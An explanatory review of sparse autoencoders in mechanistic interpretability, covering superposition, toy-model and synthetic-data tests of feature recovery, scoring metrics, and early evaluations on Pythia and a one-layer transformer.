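# Sparse autoencoders: from tests on toy models to use on frontier language models

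## What sparse autoencoders are and what they are meant to find

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes in a vector of numbers from inside the model and outputs an approximation of it, made by summing a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept the larger model works with, such as words beginning with "w" or the Golden Gate Bridge, so that a person can see what the model represents at a given moment and perhaps change it. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations of neural networks, and their use spread quickly after 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies of them in language processing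 alone.

### Activations and neurons

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. The activation that matters most here is the residual stream of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats this stream as a communication channel between layers. The model first turns each token into a vector. Each layer then applies a linear map to the current vector, computes something from the result and adds its output back to the vector. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

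The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A single MLP layer (the part of a transformer block made up of neurons) typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1.

Reading such a system neuron by neuron mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Such neurons are called polysemantic. In *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, Anthropic, the AI company where much of this work began, describes one neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In a classic vision model, one neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The coordinates of the residual stream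 are an even worse place to look, because rotating the whole stream, along with every weight matrix that touches it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so nothing makes one axis special.

### Directions instead of neurons

If concepts do not sit on single neurons, they may still sit on directions that cut across many neurons. This is the linear representation hypothesis, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, put it into the form that most SAE research has adopted. Each feature $i$ has its own direction $W_i$. When several features are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \dots$, the activation is the sum

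$$x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$$

A feature can be a complicated function of the text. Only the step from feature strengths to the activation vector has to be linear.

That definition depends on what "feature" means. The 2022 paper considers three possible meanings and leans towards the last, a property of the input to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. It acknowledges that this is slightly circular.

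The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, vectors that stand for single words, where king − man + woman lands close to queen. This evidence is patchy. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one set of embeddings, GloVe, reached 75% on analogies of this sort but fell below 30% on a larger test. They also distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which language models appear to represent as points around a circle. The weak version is hard to refute. The distinction matters for SAEs because an SAE can offer only a sum of directions, so it can describe a circle only in pieces.

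### Superposition

A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, so a model that had to keep its features perpendicular would quickly fill the residual stream. But the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. The superposition hypothesis is that networks store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, because one active feature looks like faint activity in all the features that overlap with it. If each feature is rarely active, interference is seldom a problem. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of storable features can be exponential in the number of neurons, even when later layers must be able to read each feature with a linear operation.

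Whether networks in fact do this is an empirical matter, and Elhage and colleagues built about the smallest network that could settle it. The input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability $S$ (the sparsity) and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into $m < n$ dimensions and tries to get it back:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

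ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error $\sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance weight of feature $i$. Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the network's direction for feature $i$. Its length is close to 1 if the network represents the feature and close to 0 if it does not.

When a network has two dimensions for five features, how many it keeps depends on how sparse they are. On dense data, it keeps the two most important features at right angles and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it keeps four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it keeps all five, arranged as a pentagon.

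The ReLU makes the difference. Without it, the loss behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

The left-hand sum falls as the network represents more features, and the right-hand sum rises as their directions overlap. In this linear case, the network never achieves a lower loss by representing more features than there are dimensions. With the ReLU and only one feature active, a negative overlap adds no error because the function sets the false reading to zero. A slightly negative bias $b$ lets the ReLU do the same for small positive overlaps.

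The change between regimes is abrupt. With two features and one dimension, the best solution jumps from dropping one feature to storing both in opposite directions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) classifies solutions by $r$, the number of features the network represents. If $r$ is at most $m$, the number of dimensions, no features need to overlap. If $r$ is between $m$ and $n$, the network overlaps some features and drops others. At $r = n$, it represents all $n$ features.

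Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to compute the absolute values of 100 sparse features with 40 neurons. These networks used superposition too, which shows that it can support at least some computation as well as storage. At high sparsity the neurons became polysemantic, and at intermediate sparsity some were polysemantic while others responded to a single feature, much as in real models. This resemblance is the main argument that real models also use superposition, but it is indirect evidence. Elhage and colleagues warn that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks."

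*Toy Models of Superposition* lists three ways to respond if real models also use superposition: building models without it (which would probably make them perform much worse), leaving the model unchanged and finding its overlapping directions afterwards, or combining the two. SAEs take the second approach.

### The autoencoder

Finding the directions afterwards is an old problem called sparse dictionary learning. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) treats every activation as a sparse combination of unknown vectors, which are the model's true features. The task is to learn a dictionary that contains a close match for each of these vectors.

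The SAE is one way to attempt it. In the notation of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, with $a$ for the activation and ReLU as the nonlinearity:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal L = \lVert a-\hat a\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f\rVert_1$$

The encoder, in the top line, subtracts a learned offset, takes the dot product of the result with one row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ for each hidden unit, adds a bias and sets negative values to zero (a ReLU). Each entry of $f$ is called a latent. The decoder multiplies each latent by its own column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, called its decoder direction, and sums the results. The loss is the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty equal to $\lambda$ times the sum of the latents. Later variants replace the ReLU with another function,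 or drop the penalty and limit the number of active latents directly. The SAE is trained only on activations, without labels.

A latent is a unit of a trained SAE, while a feature is something the language model is thought to represent, whether or not anyone has trained an SAE on it. Papers often use "feature" for both, which makes it easy to assume that latents correspond to the model's features when that is what the papers set out to show.

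### A worked example

Suppose a two-dimensional activation space has three features, whose directions $d_1, d_2, d_3$ have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart. This triangle is the best arrangement in Elhage and colleagues' toy model when the three features are equally important and equally sparse. The dot product of any two different directions is $\cos 120° = -\tfrac12$. The encoder in this example takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and applies ReLU, with all biases at zero.

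| Active features | Activation | Dot products | Latents after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, at strength 2 | $2d_1$ | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2, at strength 2 each | $2d_1 + 2d_2$ | 1, 1, −2 | 1, 1, 0 |
| All three, at strength 2 each | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the encoder recovers its value correctly, and the ReLU sets the false readings for the other two to zero. When two features are active, each lowers the other's reading by $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, so the encoder outputs 1 and 1 instead of 2 and 2, and the reconstruction is half as long as it should be. When all three are active, the vectors cancel and every reading is zero.

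Better encoder weights would not help. For latent 1 to equal 2 whether feature 1 fires alone, with feature 2 or with feature 3, its weight vector would need a dot product of zero with both $d_2$ and $d_3$. In two dimensions only the zero vector satisfies both conditions, and a latent with zero weights cannot detect anything. A slower method that searches for a code separately for each input could still recover the correct code in the middle row, because (2, 2, 0) has the smallest sum of all non-negative codes that reproduce that activation exactly. It could not do so in the bottom row. Lamsiyah and colleagues mention this sort of gap between a shared one-step encoder and a separate search for each input.

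The scheme can still work when features are rarely active together. If each of the three features is independently active half the time, 57% of the inputs with any active feature have two or more, and the encoder garbles those inputs. If each is active 1% of the time, the share falls to 1%.

An SAE with twice as many latents as dimensions can reconstruct every activation perfectly without learning anything about the model. It only has to give each coordinate axis one latent for its positive part and one for its negative part. The penalty in the loss discourages such codes, which use many latents at once, in favor of codes that use a few well-chosen directions.

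The sparsity penalty also makes the SAE systematically underestimate feature strengths. For a single feature at strength 2, minimising $(2-f)^2 + \lambda f$ gives $f = 2 - \lambda/2$. And if the decoder directions could grow without limit, training could shrink the latents and lengthen the directions to match, which would lower the penalty without any gain in sparsity. Cunningham and colleagues prevent this by fixing the length of each direction.

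### Measurements and uses

Two numbers accompany almost every SAE. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures,

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb E\,\lVert a-\hat a\rVert_2^2}{\mathrm{Var}(a)}$$

and it equals 1 for a perfect copy. The two usually pull against each other, since a larger budget of active latents makes a close copy easier.

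The expansion factor is the number of latents divided by the dimension of the activation. For Pythia-70M, a small open language model with a 512-dimensional residual stream, an expansion factor of 2 means 1,024 latents. The right value for a given model depends on how many features it has, which nobody knows. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that SAEs on language models always have fewer latents than there are features.

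People mostly want to use a trained SAE to detect or to intervene, and simpler methods exist for both. For detection, the simpler method is the linear probe, a linear classifier that a researcher trains with labels directly on the activations. A probe's accuracy can depend on how the researcher defines the labels. Lee and colleagues recount a 2023 experiment on a model trained on records of the board game Othello, in which probes for black against white stones were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. An SAE probe is the same kind of classifier trained on the SAE's latents.

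Intervention goes by the name of steering: changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations while it runs. With an SAE, the usual edit is to clamp one latent at a chosen value. If $f'$ is the edited set of latents, the careful version replaces $a$ with

$$a' = a + W_{\text{dec}}(f' - f)$$

which leaves the part of $a$ that the SAE failed to reconstruct where it was. Feeding the model the edited reconstruction instead would mix the effect of the edit with the damage from an imperfect copy. The simpler rival here is to add a direction computed straight from the activations, for instance the average over examples with some property minus the average over examples without it.

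### The validation problem

None of this establishes that the latents match the model's features. The loss rewards close reconstruction and sparsity, but an SAE can do well on either without finding what the model uses. Using the coordinate axes, for example, gives perfect explained variance but recovers no features. Researchers cannot check for a match directly in a real language model, because they have no list of true features to compare against. They have had to rely on four kinds of evidence: synthetic data, where the experimenter plants the features and can count how many the SAE recovers; small models, where part of the right answer is known or computable; proxy metrics, such as explained variance or how well a written description of a latent predicts where it fires; and downstream tasks, such as detecting harmful requests, where the SAE can be compared with alternatives.

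## Testing recovery on synthetic data with known features

Synthetic data avoids the validation problem because the true features are known in advance. The experimenter chooses a set of feature directions, adds a few of them together at a time to make artificial activations, trains an SAE on these activations, and compares its decoder directions with the chosen ones. The SAE is trained without access to the chosen directions, so a match means that the reconstruction and sparsity objectives were enough to recover them.

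### The 2022 experiment

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI company Conjecture, ran the test that later ones build on. They published it in December 2022 as an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. It was not obvious to them that the method would work, because the loss does not directly reward finding the features' real directions.

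The synthetic data had 512 features in 256 dimensions, each a random vector of length 1. For each sample, the researchers drew a firing probability for every feature, with certain features tending to get high probabilities together. They scaled these probabilities so that some features were much more common than others and about five fired per sample on average. Each firing feature got a random strength between 0 and 1, and the sample was the sum of the firing features, each multiplied by its strength. They trained a plain ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty (a penalty on the sum of the latents) and decoder vectors of fixed length.

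To score it, they took each true feature $d_i$, found the decoder direction $w_j$ with the highest cosine similarity to it, and averaged over the $N$ features:

$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j \cos(d_i, w_j)$$

MMCS stands for mean max cosine similarity. A perfect SAE scores 1, while 512 random directions in this space would score about 0.2.

With as many latents as features, the SAE recovered the true features almost completely for penalty coefficients from about 0.03 to 0.3. SAEs with up to eight times as many latents as features still found nearly all of them, and the surplus latents died (never fired) or duplicated others. When the penalty was too weak, the SAE reconstructed its inputs well but learned the wrong directions. Low reconstruction error was therefore not evidence that the SAE had found the true features, and MMCS with the true features can't be computed on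 a real model because those features are unknown.

On the toy data, Conjecture's team found three signs of success that can be measured without knowing the true features. Dead latents began to appear once the SAE had more latents than there were features. The two parts of the loss stayed flat over the range of sparsity penalties that gave good recovery. SAEs of different sizes also agreed with one another when the smaller one was about the right size. They reasoned that agreement indicates success because there is only one correct dictionary among many possible incorrect ones.

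Then they tried a real model, a six-layer transformer with about 31 million parameters, and the signs no longer agreed. Even the largest SAEs had no dead latents in the layer they treated as typical. The loss had no clear peaks to indicate the right size, and SAEs of different sizes often learned different directions. If taken at face value, the absence of dead latents implied more than 100,000 features in a model with a 256-dimensional residual stream. Sharkey later regretted publishing that figure, because readers took it more seriously than he had intended, and he strongly suspected that the SAEs were undertrained. He also found a flaw in the toy experiments. He had divided the penalty by the number of latents, and that alone explained why bigger SAEs needed bigger coefficients.

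*[Replication] Conjecture’s Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reproduced the toy result with open code (the original code was proprietary) and mentions further replications by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai. *[Replication] Conjecture’s Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* studied a transformer with a 32-dimensional residual stream and found that SAEs of different sizes agreed on many more than 32 directions. This agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because two SAEs that have both learned only the most common features will also agree. In the original toy plots, an SAE half the right size appears to agree with larger ones about as well as any other SAE does.

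Charlie Steiner commented that twice as many features as dimensions seemed too few for the toy data. Another reader called the ratio "very favorable" and suggested that it might explain the mismatch with the real model, where many more features would interfere with each other. This reader had expected features to pair off in opposite directions, but became less sure of this after noticing that random directions would not do so. Sharkey accepted the main point. In *Minor sparse coding update*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2023) raised the ratio from 2 to 8 and used a smaller language model with a 16-dimensional residual stream. The plots for the toy data and the real model now looked much more alike, and they attributed the earlier mismatch mostly to undertraining. Because they had changed the toy data and the model together, the comparison doesn't show how much the ratio had mattered.

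### Two ways to score recovery

MMCS lets one latent take credit for several features. Suppose an SAE with three latents faces three true features, and the cosine similarities are these:

| | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Feature 2 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Feature 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

The nearest-latent score averages the best value in each row, which gives (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85) / 3 = 0.90. The score is high even though latent A is the best match for both of the first two features and latent B matches nothing. A one-to-one score instead allows each latent only one feature and uses the pairing with the highest total. Here that pairing is 1 with A, 2 with B and 3 with C, which gives (0.95 + 0.15 + 0.85) / 3 = 0.65. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this one-to-one score and call it the mean correlation coefficient (MCC).

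The one-to-one score can also mislead, because duplicate latents can raise it. If we add a fourth latent that is an exact copy of A, feature 2 can pair with the copy, and the score rises to 0.90 although the SAE has learned nothing new. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also report a measure that detects this, which they call uniqueness. It is the number of different features that are the best match for at least one latent, divided by the number of latents. In the table, A best matches feature 1 while B and C both best match feature 3, so uniqueness is 2/3. Adding the copy of A lowers it to 1/2.

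The gap between the two scores depends on the angle between the features. Latent A can be that close to both features 1 and 2 only if they lie within about 44 degrees of each other. If they were perpendicular, a latent halfway between them would have a cosine of about 0.71 with each, and no latent could have a higher cosine with both. An SAE that has learned only blends of two features, and no individual feature, can therefore average 0.71. Counting the features matched above a stricter cutoff, such as 0.8, helps because an equal blend of two perpendicular features cannot reach it.

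Both scores also look only at directions. A latent can point exactly the right way and still fire at the wrong times.

### Features that occur together

An SAE can learn blends of features, because the L1 penalty can favour them. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024) shows this in a very simple case. The data has two sets of two features, which can be thought of as two shapes and two colours, and each sample contains one shape and one colour. The experimenters trained a small network of the kind in *Toy Models of Superposition* to compress these four features into two dimensions. The network put the two shapes at opposite ends of one axis and the two colours at opposite ends of the other. The experimenters then trained SAEs on the network's activations. The SAEs mostly learned the diagonals instead of the axes, so a latent stood for "red circle" and none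 stood for "red" or "circle".

The penalty causes this. If red and circle both have strength 1, the true latents add 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A single latent on the diagonal reconstructs the same activation at a strength of $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$, so it adds less. When the two strengths $a$ and $b$ vary independently, the diagonal scheme needs two latents, whose strengths sum to $\sqrt 2\max(a,b)$, compared with $a+b$ for the true ones. For strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, these sums average 0.94 and 1.00. The diagonal scheme's advantage is smaller in this case, but the SAEs in the experiments learned the diagonals even more cleanly.

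The obvious remedy is to include training samples that contain only one feature. When 75% of the samples did, more SAEs found the true directions, but no learning rate or penalty coefficient made them do so consistently. This is odd, because by the same arithmetic the true latents should now incur a clearly lower penalty, averaging about 0.63 against 0.77 for the diagonals. If so, the penalty does not fully explain the failures, and at least some of these SAEs probably got stuck in a poor solution during training. An extra penalty on the similarity between decoder directions did not help either. The four diagonals are exactly as far apart as the four true directions, so this penalty favors neither set.

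The experimenters acknowledge that two shapes and two colours is a very special case. There are four features and also four pairs, so an SAE has room for a latent for every pair. Ten shapes and ten colours would make 20 features and 100 pairs, each pair rare, and the experimenters expect SAEs to find the true features there. If a shape and a colour always occurred together in fixed proportion, it's not clear that calling the pair one feature would be a mistake. That leaves the case in between, where two particular features usually occur together among thousands that don't. The 2022 data had loose correlations but did not include this case.

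### More features, most of them rare

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, take up the old objection about the ratio. SAEs on language models commonly have 32 or more latents per dimension, so they planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. To favor the SAEs, they matched the settings to the data, with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. They tested four architectures, which differ mainly in how they select the latents that can fire. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest latents for each input, BatchTopK fixes the average number per input across a batch, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka trains nested subsets of the latents to each reconstruct the input.

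When all features in the data were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three architectures explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features (for BatchTopK, 3 out of 3,200 had a match above 0.8). In a second version of the data, the frequencies had a long tail, as they seem to in real models, and ranged from about one sample in 16 to one in 300,000. All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance in this version, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

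An SAE can explain two thirds of the variance with almost none of the right directions because it has so many latents in so small a space. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest one to any given vector has a cosine of about 0.35 with it. Subtracting that component removes about 12% of the vector's squared length, and 20 well-chosen subtractions remove most of it. An explained variance of 0.67 at an L0 of 20 is therefore no evidence here that an SAE has found any of the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues also show that SAEs with partly random weights do well on real models, a result covered in the later section on benchmarks.

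The 7 to 9% figure counts every feature equally, however rare. In the long-tailed data, the most common 8% of features account for roughly 55% of all firings, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. So if the 43% of features that TopK recovered were the most common ones, it missed more than half of the features but only about 1% of firings. That would be good enough for a rough account of what the model represents on ordinary text, but not for finding rare features, which are a good part of the reason for building large SAEs.

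Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on active latents, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. They do not recommend TopK on that basis, because they found no such advantage on real activations and call the synthetic result an artifact of the simplified setup. That seems right, but it also raises doubt about the failures of the other three architectures, which occurred in the same setup.

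They also argue that because their features fire independently, realistic correlations could only make the task harder. This is plausible for correlations, but other parts of the setup may make the synthetic task harder than the real one. With 20 active features in only 100 dimensions, interference is severe. For random directions, the typical false reading, relative to a feature's strength, is about the square root of the number of active features divided by the number of dimensions, or √(20/100) ≈ 0.45. Among more than 3,000 inactive features, dozens would then give a reading as high as an active one, even if every decoder direction were perfect. Language models have thousands of dimensions, and their interference may not be this severe.

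### SynthSAEBench

The benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso uses a larger space and adds the structure that Korznikov and colleagues left out. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Feature frequencies follow a power law. Two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, meant to imitate hierarchies such as a golden retriever being a dog and a dog being an animal. A feature can fire only if its parent does, only one of several siblings can fire at once, and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. The benchmark also includes weak random correlations across all the features. Training an SAE takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single high-end GPU, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could repeat every setting with five random seeds.

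The main tests differ in more than the headline ratio:

| | Features | Dimensions | Features per dimension | Active at once | Typical false reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | 512 | 256 | 2 | 5 | 0.14 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 32 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 21 | 34 | 0.21 |

The last column applies the square-root rule above. By that measure, SynthSAEBench is much closer to the 2022 data than to the 100-dimensional test, despite its high ratio.

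The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this deliberately, on the assumption that SAEs on language models are always too narrow as well. The one-to-one score divides by the number of latents or features, whichever is smaller, so an SAE could score a perfect 1 here while missing three quarters of the features. Squared error also rewards a narrow SAE for covering as much as it can, which encourages latents that mix several features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso count this as part of the problem that SAEs should solve, not as a confound.

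The tests also measure whether latents fire at the right times, in addition to whether their directions match the known features. Each latent serves as a detector for the feature it matches best. Precision is the share of the latent's firings in which the feature is present, recall is the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent detects, and F1 combines the two into one number between 0 and 1. Matryoshka SAEs scored highest among the SAEs, with an F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for linear probes.

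The comparison somewhat favors the probes. They were trained with labels, which an SAE never gets, and covered only the 4,096 most frequent features. Each probe also had its own threshold, tuned to give the best F1, whereas a latent counts as firing whenever it is above zero. Some of the gap could therefore come from thresholds rather than bad directions. The effect of L0 is consistent with this, since allowing more active latents raised recall and lowered precision. Still, the probes show that a single linear readout per feature is nearly enough to detect these common features despite superposition. An SAE's encoder could use the same information, but the SAEs did not fully use it.

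As in the 100-dimensional test, better reconstruction did not mean better recovery. Matryoshka SAEs learned the most accurate feature directions and had the best F1, but their explained variance was poor. Matching Pursuit SAEs repeatedly choose the latent that best fits whatever is still unexplained, then subtract its contribution. They had the highest explained variance but scored poorly on recovery.

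Chanin and Garriga-Alonso investigated this by varying the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the features the same. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap between features. As overlap grew, explained variance fell for the other SAEs but rose for Matching Pursuit, even though its MCC and F1 fell. The likely reason is that in a crowded space some latent nearly always happens to fit the part of the input not yet reconstructed, and a step-by-step search is good at finding it. Such chance fits also let the 100-dimensional SAEs manage without the right directions. A step-by-step search could in principle overcome the weakness of one-step encoders, but training it on reconstruction alone makes it better at exploiting these coincidences.

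Correlation between features has the same effect, but milder. Stronger correlations raised explained variance for most SAEs and slightly lowered F1, as one would expect if latents were merging features that occur together. The "red circle" problem thus seems to occur, in a weaker form, with thousands of features.

The two 2026 tests gave conflicting results about which architecture is good. Matryoshka performed best in SynthSAEBench but was among the failures in the 100-dimensional test. This may be because its nested subsets suit hierarchical data and have no hierarchy to capture when features are independent, but the tests also differ in SAE width, interference and scoring. TopK, the only success in the 100-dimensional test, was not in SynthSAEBench's main comparison. For now, a ranking on synthetic data reflects the data at least as much as the SAE.

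SynthSAEBench has the better claim to be realistic because its rankings resemble those on language models. In both settings, Matryoshka SAEs do well despite poor reconstruction, Matching Pursuit SAEs do poorly despite good reconstruction, and supervised probes are better detectors than latents. This is decent evidence that the benchmark captures something important, but the designers knew these patterns before they built it, and data with quite different structure might produce them too.

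### Where the fault lies

In SynthSAEBench, the linear representation hypothesis holds by construction, meaning that the features are directions, yet SAEs still fall short. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is in the architectures and training, "not in the representation hypothesis." They are responding to a common explanation for SAEs' disappointing results on language models, which is that the models' features may not be directions, in which case no SAE could find them.

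Only the first half of that follows. SAEs can fail even when every feature is a direction, so a failure on a language model does not show that the hypothesis is false. But the experiment assumes the hypothesis, so it cannot test it. A language model could have features that aren't directions, such as the circle of weekdays, and an SAE could also be bad at finding the ones that are. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concede most of this in their list of limitations: some concepts may not be linear, real networks may have properties that nobody has thought to model, and nobody knows what number of features or strength of correlation would be realistic.

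SAEs did not recover every feature in this synthetic data, which makes their failures on real models harder to interpret. A failure on a language model could come from the model's representations or from the SAE's training, and the failure alone doesn't show which. If SAEs had recovered everything here, such a failure would have pointed to something about the model's representations.

Using the benchmark as a minimum standard has a similar problem. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe it as a lower bound, because an SAE that fails under ideal assumptions has little hope of working on a real model. But the data is ideal only in being linear. They set the overlap between features to about what a billion features would produce in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. By their calculation, a model with 6,000 dimensions would have less overlap even with ten trillion features. If real models have fewer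 features or more dimensions than the benchmark assumes, an SAE might do worse on the benchmark than on a real model. Failing the benchmark is therefore a good reason to doubt an architecture, but doesn't quite prove that it would fail on a real model.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose, as future work, building synthetic models under rival hypotheses, such as one model whose features are directions and another whose features lie on curved surfaces. Researchers could then train the same SAEs on each model and see which failures look more like those on language models.

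## Testing on small models where part of the answer is known

Researchers don't choose the features of a trained language model, as they do with synthetic data, but they can sometimes work out independently what a particular latent should do. For example, a program can tell from character codes whether a token is in Arabic script, and replaying a chess game shows where the pieces stand. From 2023 on, researchers used such partial answers, along with human and automated ratings, to test SAEs on models small enough to experiment on with little compute. These tests are a middle step between synthetic data and production models such as Claude 3 Sonnet, although some of them appeared after the first work on production models.

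### Pythia and the first comparisons

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and the larger Pythia-410M. Each run took less than an hour on one GPU. To test whether latents are easier to explain than other directions in the same space, they used a procedure developed at OpenAI. GPT-4 reads five text fragments on which a latent fires strongly and writes a description of the latent. GPT-3.5 then uses only this description to predict the latent's value on every token of ten other fragments, five on which the latent fires strongly and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

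The scores were modest in absolute terms. Among the first five latents of one SAE, the one described as words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, the one for legal terms scored 0.19, and one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so that description was useless. But on average, latents in the early layers scored far higher than random directions, the stream's own coordinates, or the directions found by two older methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds the directions of greatest variance, and ICA finds directions whose values are least bell-shaped.

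The SAE's advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4 ICA did about as well, and in the last layer the SAE was barely ahead of the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that latents in late layers may be best explained by their effect on the output, which the scoring procedure doesn't measure. That is plausible, but they acknowledge that SAEs may simply work less well in those layers.

They also ran a causal test on indirect object identification. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the model should continue with "Bob". They ran Pythia-410M on sentences like this and on versions with Vanessa in Bob's place. They then copied latent values from the Vanessa run into the Bob run, a few latents at a time, and measured how close the model's predictions came to those for Vanessa. In a middle layer, they needed to change fewer latents than principal components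 to get equally close, and the edits were smaller overall. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage.

Sparser SAEs left the predictions further from the target, even after many edits, because copying latents cannot transfer what the SAE fails to reconstruct. Replacing layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its SAE reconstruction lost enough information to raise perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) from 25 to 40. PCA was also an easy baseline to beat, since it isn't designed to isolate names, and a direction computed from labelled examples would have been a stronger comparison.

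### A one-layer transformer

A few weeks later, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reported on a much simpler model, a transformer with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons. The researchers trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on the activations of those neurons, not on the residual stream, using 8 billion data points. Most of their analysis concerns an SAE with 4,096 latents.

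Because the model has only one layer, a single nearly linear step separates its neurons from the output, so Bricken and colleagues could directly compute which next tokens each latent makes more likely. This simplicity also limits the result, because features are more likely to be linear in such a model than in a deep one. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge this, but cite the work on Pythia as a reason to expect the findings to carry over.

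"Towards Monosemanticity" studied four latents whose meaning a program could check. One fires on Arabic script, one on Hebrew, one on DNA sequences and one on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The paper compared each latent's activity with a formula that estimates how much likelier a string is in that kind of text than in the training text as a whole. It also looked for the most similar latent in an SAE trained on a second transformer, which differed from the first only in its random seed.

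| Latent | Correlation with the formula | Correlation with the closest latent in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

The latents agree more closely with each other than with the formulas, which suggests that the formulas are partly wrong. The DNA formula rejects sequences that contain spaces, and the base64 formula accepts hexadecimal strings, which have a separate latent in the SAE. These explanations came after the results, and two SAEs trained in the same way on similar models may share their mistakes, but the examples support the explanations.

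Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic latent fires. That share is 98% when the latent is strongly active and 25% when it is barely active, which is still almost 200 times the share in the training data. Bricken and colleagues found the same decline in other latents. They suggest that a latent might point at a slight angle to the feature it ought to match, which would make its weak activations the least reliable.

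The best evidence that these latents reflect the model, and not only its training text, is their effect on the model's output. An SAE is not trained on what the rest of the model does with the activations, so these effects are an independent check. The Arabic latent makes Arabic characters more likely as the next token, and removing it made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron has the same function. The neuron whose activity was most similar responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

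Bricken and colleagues had picked these four because they were easy to check. For a fairer sample, one of them rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw examples from the whole range of activity, because a polysemantic neuron can seem to have a single meaning in its strongest examples. The median score was 0 for neurons, meaning that he could not form a hypothesis, and 12 for latents, on a scale where they considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. A single rater who was also an author is weak evidence, and the sample excluded the 11% of latents that never fired or fired less than once in a million examples. Still, the gap is very large, and ratings by Anthropic's Claude also favored the latents. Given a description of a latent, Claude identified the tokens that the latent promotes with 74% accuracy, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

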